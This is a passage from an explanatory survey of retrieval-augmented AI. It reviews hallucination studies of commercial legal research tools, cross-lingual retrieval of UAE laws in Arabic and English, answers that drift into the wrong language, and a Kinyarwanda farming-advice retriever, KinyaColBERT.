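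The researchers judged whether each answer was correct, meaning true and relevant, and whether its sources supported it. A partial answer could count as correct. As an example, they used the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in 2015.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Correct, with sources that support it | "Yes", citing *Obergefell* |
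| Incomplete | A refusal, an irrelevant reply, or a correct answer without sources | "Yes", with no citation |
| Hallucinated | Any false statement, or a source that does not support the claim | "No", or "Yes" citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

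| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched the low rate of Lexis+ AI only because it rarely gave a full answer. With 202 questions, the 95% interval is about 12% to 23% for the Lexis+ AI rate and 27% to 40% for Westlaw's, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

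The paper shows GPT-4's hallucination rate only in a chart. *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026) gives it as 43%. All three products therefore hallucinated less often than GPT-4 alone, but GPT-4 is a rough baseline because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which models and prompts the products used. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it answer questions that a more cautious system would have declined.

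As in the medical study by Kim and colleagues, one false statement is enough for the whole answer to count as false, so longer answers are more likely to fail. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. This may explain part of the difference in their hallucination rates, though longer answers also give a lawyer more statements to check. Hallucinations were slightly more common on questions specific to a place or time, but they were also frequent on general legal research questions.

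### Errors with a real source behind them

Checking that a cited case exists would not have caught most of the errors that Magesh and colleagues describe.

Westlaw's tool misstated the holding of *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court case on how much a fraudster must repay after deceiving banks into lending money. The law reduces the debt by any part of the lost property that the victim has recovered. According to the tool's answer, *Robers* established that a bank recovers part of the loan money when it receives the collateral, such as a house. The Supreme Court held the opposite, because the property the banks had lost was the money, not the collateral. The case is real and addresses the right question, so a lawyer would have to read the decision to find the mistake.

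In another answer, Lexis+ AI relied on overruled law. It said that police may search parts of a car for identification when a driver cannot produce any, and that the California case *Arturo D.* upheld such a search. It cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A search engine would naturally return *Lopez* because it discusses the old rule at length.

Location caused a mistake by Ask Practical Law AI. Federal appeals courts each cover a group of states, called a circuit, and their rulings bind the lower federal courts there. The question was whether the Fifth Circuit allows a ban on buying guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders. The tool answered yes, which was the national rule. The article it cited went on to explain that the Fifth Circuit had found this law unconstitutional. (The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, after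 the test, so the legal position has changed again.)

A tool can also accept a false premise in a question. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) recounts that, before the main test, the researchers asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. The results above exclude this example, and such errors were rare in the main test. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user, and accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise.

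Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool had retrieved, and estimated how often each cause contributed. An answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
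| The model misread the source or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, whose retrieved documents often looked relevant. In one case, Westlaw's tool attributed a position on digital property to a court that was only reporting the view of the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*.

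Retrieval can require legal reasoning. One bar-exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Because the question included the words "motion to dismiss", Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on such motions in bankruptcy and patent cases. The issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have identified before searching.

Westlaw's answers sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations to cases marked as bad law but kept the sentences based on them. If so, this apparent safeguard left lawyers with no source to check for the least reliable statements.

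### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said that nobody should use Ask Practical Law AI to research cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". Magesh and colleagues replied that they had asked for access to that tool three times and that Thomson Reuters had refused each time.

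Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they added the Westlaw results within days. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the company's preferred tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI. But it was also about twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI, so the objection had some merit.

Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, responded that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would have raised Westlaw's score in the Stanford study only from 42% to 67%, so the rest of the gap must come from different questions or a looser definition of an error. Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose, and acknowledge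 that their rates are not estimates for everyday use. But outsiders could not check the company's tests, and the companies had published no results before the study.

LexisNexis used the first version of the Stanford study in an advertisement titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. According to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, the company also complained that the researchers had not contacted it and maintained that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. For a second-generation product in 2024, it said it was promising "not perfection" but still guaranteed that all linked citations were free of hallucination.

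Marketing across the industry has become more careful since then, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. A later LexisNexis page lists ways Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination. An article by a LexisNexis executive has "hallucination-free" in its American title but not in its British one, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*.

### Law students with two kinds of AI

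The Stanford study graded unedited answers, but lawyers rework what a tool gives them. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues included that reworking in their tests for *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They compared Vincent AI, a retrieval tool from the legal publisher vLex, with o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. o1-preview had no legal database.

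The trial involved 127 law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota (Michigan Law, 2025). Each completed six tasks that the researchers had developed with practising lawyers, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, arranged at random.

Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview on the tasks where the gains were significant. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an earlier trial of GPT-4 without retrieval, found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality.

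vLex reports in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that students using Vincent had far fewer hallucinations in their finished work than those using o1-preview, and fewer than students with no AI. Schwarcz and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, describing the numbers for Vincent and no AI as roughly the same. Students working without AI also misstate cases, so a rate close to theirs is a useful result.

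The trial cannot show how much of Vincent's advantage came from retrieval, because the two tools also differed in their underlying models and instructions. The participants were students, and experienced lawyers might catch more errors or gain less. Schwarcz later co-authored a randomised trial of about 100 students, which found that newer tools led to better work than earlier models, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

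### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The 17% and 33% rates are for products from spring 2024, and later evidence does not show how far they have fallen. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review from July, finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, each at a single point in time. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), from October, still cites the Stanford figures for commercial tools. Magesh and colleagues held back a random half of their questions for future tests, so it should be possible to repeat the study fairly.

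The most favourable result comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In October 2025 it compared three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with human lawyers on 200 research questions. All four AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another on average, with the legal products only just ahead of ChatGPT, according to *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The specialised products therefore added little on these questions. Questions spanning several jurisdictions remained difficult for all four products.

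LexisNexis and Westlaw are missing from the published results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. A vendor with a good score has less reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's tools perform.

An independent test of the two largest publishers' tools was much less favourable. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that compare the law of all 50 states. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with reference answers taken from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand.

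| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard retrieval, best earlier result | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, the group's own tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Both commercial tools were less accurate than ordinary retrieval. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the existing laws. One question was whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Alabama has such a law and Alaska does not. Westlaw's tool answered yes for both, citing unrelated sections of Alaska's code, and Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list.

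STARA shows that how legal text is prepared matters. Ordinary retrieval can return a clause without the definition that changes its meaning. STARA divides a state's code into provisions and records where each belongs. It then attaches the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions a lawyer would need to understand each provision, and a language model judges whether the provision is relevant.

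Two features of the test favour STARA. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, so the researchers gave it a shortened version of the background information that the other systems received. They also checked many of STARA's apparent errors and found that the government lawyers had missed real laws, which raised its accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not recheck the commercial tools' apparent errors, some of which may also have been correct answers, so the fair comparison is with STARA's original 83%. None of these figures can be compared with the 2024 rates, because answering a yes-or-no survey question is a different task from answering an open question with citations.

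*Commit or Abstain?* cites a study in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public list of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The growth in cases partly reflects wider use, and most of the cases involve people representing themselves, so the list does not give an error rate for commercial tools.

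Some recent cases do involve those tools. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a defence lawyer admitted that his office had used CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw, to draft two briefs in an appeal over a drug sentence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026), the judges first suspected AI because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". The briefs contained three quotations that appear in no legal authority and misrepresented what the courts had decided in two cases. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* reports that the authorities cited for the quotations were all genuine, so checking that they existed would not have revealed the errors.

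## Arabic and English: retrieving UAE laws across two languages

The tests of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw used English questions and English documents. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), people ask about the law in both Arabic and English, and a company's files may hold a law in only one of them. The retriever may then have to match a question in one language with a passage in the other. Embeddings should allow this, because they are meant to reflect meaning whatever the language.

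Supplying a law's text to a general-purpose model matters more for Gulf laws than for famous ones. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three freely accessible models in Arabic and English on the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and its Saudi counterpart, without supplying any documents. The models were almost always right about the GDPR, but they invented most of their citations for the Saudi law and presented them with high confidence. The language of the question made little difference.

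### Every pairing of question and document

Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025), in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, built two test collections from companies' real documents, one of 390 UAE laws and the other of travel pages. For each document, they randomly kept either the Arabic or the English version. If they had kept both, the retriever could always have found the version in the language of the question, and the test would not have measured retrieval across languages.

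DataMorgana, a program that uses a language model to generate test questions from documents, wrote half the questions in Arabic and half in English regardless of the document's language, so the test covers all four pairings of question and document language. Some questions were full sentences, and others were short phrases like those people type into a search box. Half stayed close to the documents' wording. For the laws, half the questions were written as if by someone who needed advice and half as if by someone who was just curious.

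The system retrieved 20 passages, a re-ranker kept five, and a language model wrote an answer from those five alone. The model had strict instructions to use the language of the question. Another language model compared each answer with the expected one. Native speakers checked this grading on 200 questions from Wikipedia and agreed with it, or found the case debatable, 95% of the time in English and 98% in Arabic.

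Amiraz and colleagues call Arabic a low-resource language, although it has far more text than most languages and ranks in the top 20 of Massoud and Ahmadi's index. A retriever that struggles with Arabic is therefore unlikely to do better with a language that has a hundredth of the text.

### Failures at three stages

BGE-M3, a multilingual model, was the better of the two embedding models in the study. With it as the retriever, the system answered 60% of the questions about laws correctly, compared with 27% for the same language model without retrieval. The 60% is the combined result of three stages, each of which can fail.

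| Stage | Success means | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One of the 20 passages contains the answer | 82% |
| Re-ranking | One of the five remaining passages still contains it | 89% |
| Generation | The model turns that passage into a right answer | 79% |

Each rate applies only to the questions that survived the stage before, so the rates multiply:

0.82 × 0.89 × 0.79 ≈ 0.58

The estimate is slightly below the measured 60% because it omits questions the model gets right without a suitable passage. Amiraz and colleagues found that the model still answers correctly about 10% of the time when no suitable passage turns up. The first two stages deliver the answer for about 73% of questions, so adding 10% of the remaining 27% brings the estimate to 60%.

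None of the three stages looks bad by itself, but together they fail on two answers in five. Even a perfect retriever would raise accuracy only to about 70%, since the other two stages would still fail at the same rates. To be right 90% of the time, a system with three equally good stages would need each one to succeed in about 97% of cases.

The 10% is also lower than the 27% the model scored without any passages. The instruction to answer only from the passages probably explains much of this, because a model that follows it will not use what it learned in training. The questions on which the search fails may also be harder. Either way, a failed search left the user worse off than no search, as in some of the medical tests.

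### One ranked list, two languages

Accuracy was much higher when the question and the law were in the same language. With BGE-M3, it was 68% for these questions but 30% for English questions about Arabic laws, barely above the 27% without retrieval. The drop was smaller for Arabic questions about English laws, apparently because BGE-M3 favours English passages when the question is in English.

The weaker retriever, multilingual-E5, had trouble in both directions:

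| Question | Document | Laws: answer in the top 20 | Laws: right answer | Travel: answer in the top 20 | Travel: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 88% | 67% | 90% | 86% |
| English | English | 88% | 70% | 95% | 86% |
| Arabic | English | 51% | 38% | 55% | 38% |
| English | Arabic | 41% | 22% | 64% | 62% |

English questions about Arabic documents did worst on the laws but much better than Arabic questions about English documents on the travel pages, so neither direction is always harder. The choice of retriever matters more. On the travel pages, the two retrievers were about equally accurate when the question and document were in the same language (84% with BGE-M3 and 86% with multilingual-E5). When the languages differed, accuracy was 75% with BGE-M3 and 50% with multilingual-E5. A company that tested only English questions on English documents would have no reason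 to prefer either retriever.

The retriever could have failed because it represents a question badly when the answer is in another language, or because it ranks the right passage too low in a list that mixes both languages. To separate these causes, Amiraz and colleagues told the retriever which language the right document was in and let it search only that half of the collection. The failures mostly disappeared. The retriever could match an English question to its Arabic passage when it searched only Arabic passages, so the fault was in comparing passages across languages.

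As an example with invented numbers, suppose an English question about notice periods scores 0.61 against the Arabic passage that answers it. Other Arabic passages score 0.55 or less, so the right one ranks first in an Arabic-only list. But two dozen English passages on other points of employment law score between 0.62 and 0.67 because they share the question's language. In a combined list the right passage ranks 25th, so it isn't among the 20 that go to the re-ranker.

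Because a real system does not know in advance which language the answer is in, the researchers had the retriever take the ten best Arabic passages and the ten best English ones. This raised the share of questions with the answer in the top 20 by 3 to 5 percentage points for BGE-M3 and by about 20 for multilingual-E5, without significant harm to questions whose answer was in the same language. If the later stages kept their success rates, a 20-point gain in retrieval would raise the share of correct answers by about 14 points, and a 4-point gain would raise it by about 3.

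The equal split suits this test because the collection was half Arabic and half English. In a collection that is 95% English, half the places would go to a small set of mostly irrelevant Arabic passages. With 13 languages, each would get only one or two of the 20 places. Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge both problems but do not solve them.

They also tested translating the question, which brought substantial improvements too. However, a translator has to choose the legal term that the statute uses. *Evaluating Cross-Language Information Retrieval Models on Indonesian–Arabic Fiqh Texts* reports that when Indonesian questions were used to search classical Arabic works of Islamic law, standard machine translation failed on strict legal terms, but a language model with a prompt about the field captured them.

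Another option is to translate the whole collection into one language and search that, but this works only for documents that someone has translated. Decree's *Lex AI Update* reports that the assistant on a website for Omani law used to search only the site's English translations and missed legislation that existed only in Arabic, so the developers changed it to search both the English and Arabic databases.

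### The same bias with 13 languages

Amiraz and colleagues used private companies' documents partly because most earlier work relied on Wikipedia, which is in models' training data and covers languages very unevenly. The bias also appears on Wikipedia, and it affects re-rankers as well as retrievers. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, searched Wikipedia in 13 languages for the answers to about 2,700 general-knowledge questions. For each question, BGE-M3 fetched 50 passages and a re-ranker kept five. With one widely used re-ranker, 60% to 70% of the passages kept were in English or the question's language.

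For the question "Who plays the blue lady in The Fifth Element?", the re-ranker filled the first five places with passages in the question's language that did not contain the answer. A passage in another language contained the answer but ranked tenth, and the model made up an answer.

To estimate the loss, Wang and colleagues split the 50 passages by language, had the model answer separately from the top five in each language, and counted only the best answer. They scored each answer by the share of three-character sequences in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's. The average score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.9% to 63.6%, and for questions in Arabic from 32.7% to 53.6%.

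This shows that useful passages were often among the 50 and that the re-ranker discarded them. The size of the gain is less certain, because the procedure gives the model up to 13 attempts and uses the correct answer to pick the best one, which a working system could not do. Some of the improvement would come from the extra attempts even with an unbiased re-ranker.

Researchers disagree about whether retrievers favour English. Wang and colleagues find a preference for English as well as for the language of the question. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) attributes most of the apparent preference for English to answers being more often in English documents. After correcting for this, it finds that retrievers mainly favour documents in the same language as the question. Consistent with this, *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?*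 (2025) finds that multilingual-E5 prefers the question's language almost as strongly as BM25 does, a keyword search method that can hardly match texts in different languages except through names and numbers.

*SHIFT* (2026) groups the repairs into three kinds. Developers can retrain the embedding model, which takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for a new combination of languages. They can translate each question into several languages, search in each, and merge the lists. Or they can correct the embeddings afterwards, for example by subtracting each language's average embedding from the embeddings of all passages in that language, so that they reflect less of whether a passage is in Arabic or English and more of its meaning.

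*LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) makes a more selective correction by removing the parts of an embedding that identify the language. After this edit, fewer of the irrelevant passages in the top 20 results were in the question's language, and the top 20 included more right answers.

### Answers that drift into English

A system can retrieve the right passage and still reply in the wrong language. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied this by always giving the model the correct passages instead of having it search for them. They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections and had GPT-4o translate everything into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. People checked the translations. The question, instructions and four worked examples were always in the same language as each other, and only the language of the passages changed. The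 prompt told the model which language to answer in.

Llama-3-8B answered Chinese questions in Chinese 92.0% of the time when the passages were in Chinese, but 68.4% of the time when they were in English. Arabic was steadier, but on the same collection nearly 15% of the answers to Arabic questions were still in another language when the passages were in English.

Answers in the wrong language were mostly in English, usually even when the passages were in Arabic or Russian. The pattern was weaker on one of the three collections, where English made up less than a third of the wrong-language answers in some pairings that involved Arabic. Worked examples, a standard way to improve answers, made wrong-language answers more common. For Russian questions, they nearly doubled the overlap with the reference answers but cut the share of answers in Russian from 99.1% to 89.5%.

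Li and colleagues conclude that the models understand the passages but switch to the wrong language while writing, often partway through their reasoning. As evidence, they report that GPT-4o judged 53.4% of Llama's answers to Arabic questions with English passages correct in meaning, regardless of the language they were written in. Many of the mismatches were also only names spelled differently.

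Drift seems to be only part of the problem in their own results. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences an answer shares with a reference. For Chinese questions, BLEU was 0.212 with Chinese passages and 0.086 with English ones. Translating the stray answers back into Chinese raised the score only to 0.135, so about 60% of the loss remained, though the translation step may have added errors.

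Before the model chooses each token, their method multiplies the scores of tokens in the wanted language by 1.1 and those of tokens in other languages by 0.9, leaving digits and punctuation unchanged. For Chinese questions with English passages, this raised the share of answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6%, and BLEU from 0.086 to 0.155. For Arabic questions with English passages, it raised the share of answers in Arabic from 85.4% to 96.4%. Banning foreign tokens altogether on the Chinese questions shortened the reasoning to about a third of its length and made the answers worse.

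The method needs no training, but it needs access to the model's token scores, so a user of a chat service cannot apply it. It also sorts tokens partly by their script, which is easy for Arabic and English but much harder for a language that uses the same letters as English.

Language also affects which passage a model relies on when two disagree. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) finds that models prefer passages in the question's language or in Latin script, which makes their answers inconsistent. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) gave three models a document in one language and an English document altered to contradict it. The models preferred to cite the document in the question's language, and a closer match between embeddings did not reliably explain this, so fixing the embeddings might not remove the preference. In a legal service, a model asked a question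 in English may therefore cite an outdated English translation instead of the amended Arabic law.

### Right answers the model cannot express

In some languages, a model may arrive at the right answer internally but fail to output it. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this with single-word translation. They used 400 words and 108 language pairs, from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages.

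A language model computes each token in a series of steps called layers, and normally only the last layer's result becomes text. Researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to convert the results of earlier layers into text too, which gives a rough view of the computation. For example, when a model translates a Spanish word into Marathi, the logit lens might show the English word "cat" in a middle layer and a wrong Marathi word in the last one.

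Bafna's team counted a word as solved internally if any earlier layer held a correct translation in any language other than the source. They then calculated

translation loss proportion = (words solved internally but wrong in the final output) / (all words wrong in the final output)

If a model gets 40 of 100 words right, and 45 of the 60 failures were correct in an earlier layer, the proportion is 45/60, or 75%, so most failures happened in the last step, where the model puts the answer into the target language.

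This proportion was above half in 65% of the language pairs for Aya-23, a model built for many languages, and in 78% for Llama-3.1, both with 8 billion parameters. It was highest for languages with few resources, reaching 91.1% for Llama from Spanish into Marathi. The correct intermediate answers were most often in English (48.5% in Llama and 30.7% in Aya), and the rest were mainly in other well-resourced languages.

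The count is lenient, because one match in any layer and any language is enough. Some of these "solved" words may therefore be fleeting associations. But more than 90% of the words the models translated correctly had also appeared earlier in another language, which suggests that passing through another language is a normal route to an answer. Bafna and colleagues also tried a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on four language pairs. It wrote more of the words correctly, but the final step still caused a large share of the failures.

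They tested only single words and do not claim that the result holds for every task. If it extends to longer answers, a retrieved passage cannot fix this failure, because the model already has the answer but cannot express it in the language. It might work better to have the model answer in English and pass the result to a dedicated translation system. However, the languages with the worst problem often lack a good translation system.

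### Telugu and Bengali

For some languages, retrieval has not helped at all. In *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen models answer questions in seven languages, with and without three passages retrieved from Wikipedia in many languages. Like Wang and colleagues, they measure the share of the correct answer's three-character sequences that appear in the model's answer.

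| Model | Arabic, without → with retrieval | Bengali, without → with retrieval | Telugu, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.9% → 40.1% | 10.2% → 10.2% | 7.1% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.1% → 32.7% | 12.9% → 4.8% | 11.2% → 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% → 41.1% | 17.8% → 13.9% | 16.7% → 11.3% |

Ordinary retrieval helped all three models in Arabic but none in Bengali or Telugu. Qi's team say that answering without retrieval is often nearly optimal for these two languages. Their method trains the model to search first in the question's language, then in the other languages, and finally in English if it still needs more information. It gave the best average across the seven languages, but for Qwen3-8B no method beat answering without retrieval in Bengali or Telugu.

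The "nearly optimal" performance was still very poor. No score in either language reached 18%, so the result does not show that a Telugu speaker should trust the model's memory. It also comes from small models and the base version of multilingual-E5, the retriever family that strongly prefers the question's language, so a better retriever might change it. Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary retrieval and the other methods they compared lost accuracy sharply once the collection held more than two languages. A collection split equally between Arabic and English does not have this problem.

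Because no one had marked which passages contained the answers, the researchers could not tell whether the search had failed or the model had failed to use the right passage. In the word-translation experiment, another model, Aya-23, had a correct answer in some earlier layer for 84.6% of Spanish words and 76.1% of Hindi words, but only 25.3% of Telugu words. A model that understands so few Telugu words would probably get little from a Telugu passage even if the search had found the right one.

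## Kinyarwanda: finding farming advice that search models miss

Rwandan farmers who phone for advice ask in Kinyarwanda, and the government's farming guides are also in Kinyarwanda, so the retriever does not have to match text across two languages as it did with the UAE laws. It can still miss the right passage. In *KinyaColBERT*, Nzeyimana and Rubungo (2025) tested BGE-M3 and multilingual-E5, the two embedding models from the UAE study, on Kinyarwanda farming questions. Each put the right section of the guides among its first five results only about 60% of the time.

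Nzeyimana and Rubungo suspect two causes. The models saw little Kinyarwanda in training, and their tokenisers cut Kinyarwanda words into pieces that mean nothing.

### One word in five pieces

Kinyarwanda builds long words by adding prefixes and suffixes to a stem. One of the test questions is *Ni ibihe bikoresho bishobora kwifashishwa mu kubundikira imishwi?*, or "What tools and materials can be used to cover and keep chicks warm?" The word *kwifashishwa*, "to be used", has six parts:

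| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ku- | "to" (it becomes kw- before a vowel) |
| -ii- | "oneself" |
| -fash- | "help", the stem |
| -ish- | "by means of" |
| -w- | makes the verb passive |
| -a | a verb ending |

To use something, in Kinyarwanda, is to help oneself by means of it.

Multilingual BERT, an older model from Google, has a tokeniser that splits this word into *k*, *wi*, *fas*, *his* and *hwa*. The piece *fas* lacks the last letter of the stem, *his* joins that letter to half of a suffix, and *hwa* joins the other half to the two endings. Developers build a tokeniser's list from letter sequences that are common in the training text. Nearly all of multilingual BERT's training text was in other languages, so the stem *fash* was not common enough to be included.

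Bad splits make related words harder to recognise. Kinyarwanda verbs change their prefix with the subject, so *ashobora* means "he or she can" and *dushobora* means "we can". If the tokeniser cuts the two forms at different points, they may share few pieces or none.

Unrelated words can also share a piece by accident. The tokeniser cuts *imishwi* ("chicks") into *im*, *ish* and *wi*, and *wi* is also a piece of *kwifashishwa* ("to be used"). In the first word it is the end of the stem, while in the second it is a mixture of two prefixes. The model computes each piece's embedding partly from the surrounding text, so *wi* does not get the same embedding in both words, but the model was trained on little Kinyarwanda from which to learn the difference.

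### Matching word by word

KinyaColBERT combines a better way of splitting words with a search method called late interaction, which comes from an earlier retriever, ColBERT. An ordinary embedding model turns a whole passage into one list of numbers. ColBERT keeps a separate list for every token. It processes the question and the passage separately and compares them only at the end, hence "late", so a developer can compute the passages' embeddings in advance. The score is

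s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word of the question and dⱼ that of the j-th word of the passage. For each question word, the retriever finds the most similar word in the passage, and then it adds up these best similarities.

In an invented example, a question contains the words "tools", "cover" and "chicks", and a passage on rearing poultry contains "lamps", "warm" and "chicks".

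| Question word | "lamps" | "warm" | "chicks" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| cover | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| chicks | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The passage scores 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2. A passage on covering seedlings with straw might match "cover" at 0.9 but "tools" at only 0.5 and "chicks" at 0.3, for a total of 1.7. It ranks lower because nothing in it matches "chicks" well.

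The original ColBERT applies this formula to tokens, which suits English better than Kinyarwanda. With multilingual BERT's tokeniser, *imishwi* ("chicks"), the word that matters most, adds only three terms to the sum, while *kwifashishwa* ("to be used") adds five and so counts for more. An accidental match on a piece such as *wi* also adds to the score.

KinyaColBERT first uses a grammar analyser to divide each Kinyarwanda word into its stem, prefixes and suffixes and label its part of speech. A small neural network combines these into one embedding for the word, and a larger one then adjusts that embedding to the rest of the sentence. The formula therefore compares whole words. The part-of-speech labels also let the retriever skip prepositions and punctuation. Proper names and numbers have no such structure, so the system can still split them by letter frequency.

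Nzeyimana and Rubungo trained the networks on 1.2 million Kinyarwanda documents for 21 days on eight graphics cards, and then on farming questions for about seven hours. This approach requires retraining the search model, but the language model that writes the answers would not need retraining.

### Scores on Rwandan farming questions

Nzeyimana and Rubungo built the test collection from guides to crops, livestock, subsidies and insurance published by the Rwanda Agriculture and Animal Resources Development Board. They divided the guides into 1,025 topics. Five people with a farming background read each topic in a phone app and spoke the questions a farmer might ask a call centre, sometimes with a greeting. This produced about 21,000 questions. About 19,000 were used for training, and 329 on separate topics were used for the final test.

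The researchers also translated the questions and guides into English with Google Translate and ran the rival retrievers on the translations. The table gives Hit@5 and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the measure used for the Kazakh system.

| Retriever | Kinyarwanda: Hit@5 | Kinyarwanda: MRR | English translation: Hit@5 | English translation: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinyaColBERT | 96.4% | 0.89 | Not tested | Not tested |
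| Voyage AI, large (commercial) | 84.5% | 0.72 | 92.7% | 0.82 |
| ColBERT | 75.7% | 0.63 | 83.6% | 0.74 |
| multilingual-E5 | 61.7% | 0.48 | 85.1% | 0.72 |
| BGE-M3 | 58.1% | 0.45 | 87.2% | 0.76 |
| OpenAI, large (commercial) | 46.2% | 0.33 | 90.9% | 0.83 |
| Jina v3 | 31.9% | 0.24 | 86.6% | 0.76 |

OpenAI's model found the right topic twice as often after translation, although the advice was the same, so the difficulty was the language and not the farming content. Translation also closed most of the gap to KinyaColBERT. The remaining difference, 96.4% against 92.7%, is 12 questions out of 329, and it shrinks to about four with ten results instead of five. A service that relied on translation would have to translate every question, which adds delay, cost and a chance of error.

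The result was very different on the 196 development questions. Voyage AI's large model had a Hit@5 of 82.1% in Kinyarwanda but 63.8% in English, and no retriever using the translation exceeded 72.4%, while KinyaColBERT reached 93.9%. The small number of topics may explain the difference. If each topic had the usual 20 or so questions, the final test covered only about 16 topics and the development set about ten.

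Only KinyaColBERT and ColBERT had trained on questions about these guides, so the commercial services were at a disadvantage. ColBERT is the fairer comparison, but it started from a smaller model with a different training history. Nzeyimana and Rubungo did not run a test that changed only how words are split. When each word was represented by 128 numbers, the two retrievers were almost level on the development questions (MRR 0.79 for ColBERT and 0.78 for KinyaColBERT), but KinyaColBERT was well ahead on the final test (0.79 against 0.63). Word analysis probably helps, but these results do not show by how much.

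The people who wrote the questions had the answers on screen, so they may have used wording closer to the guides than a farmer who had never seen them would.

### Farmers' words and official words in Bengali

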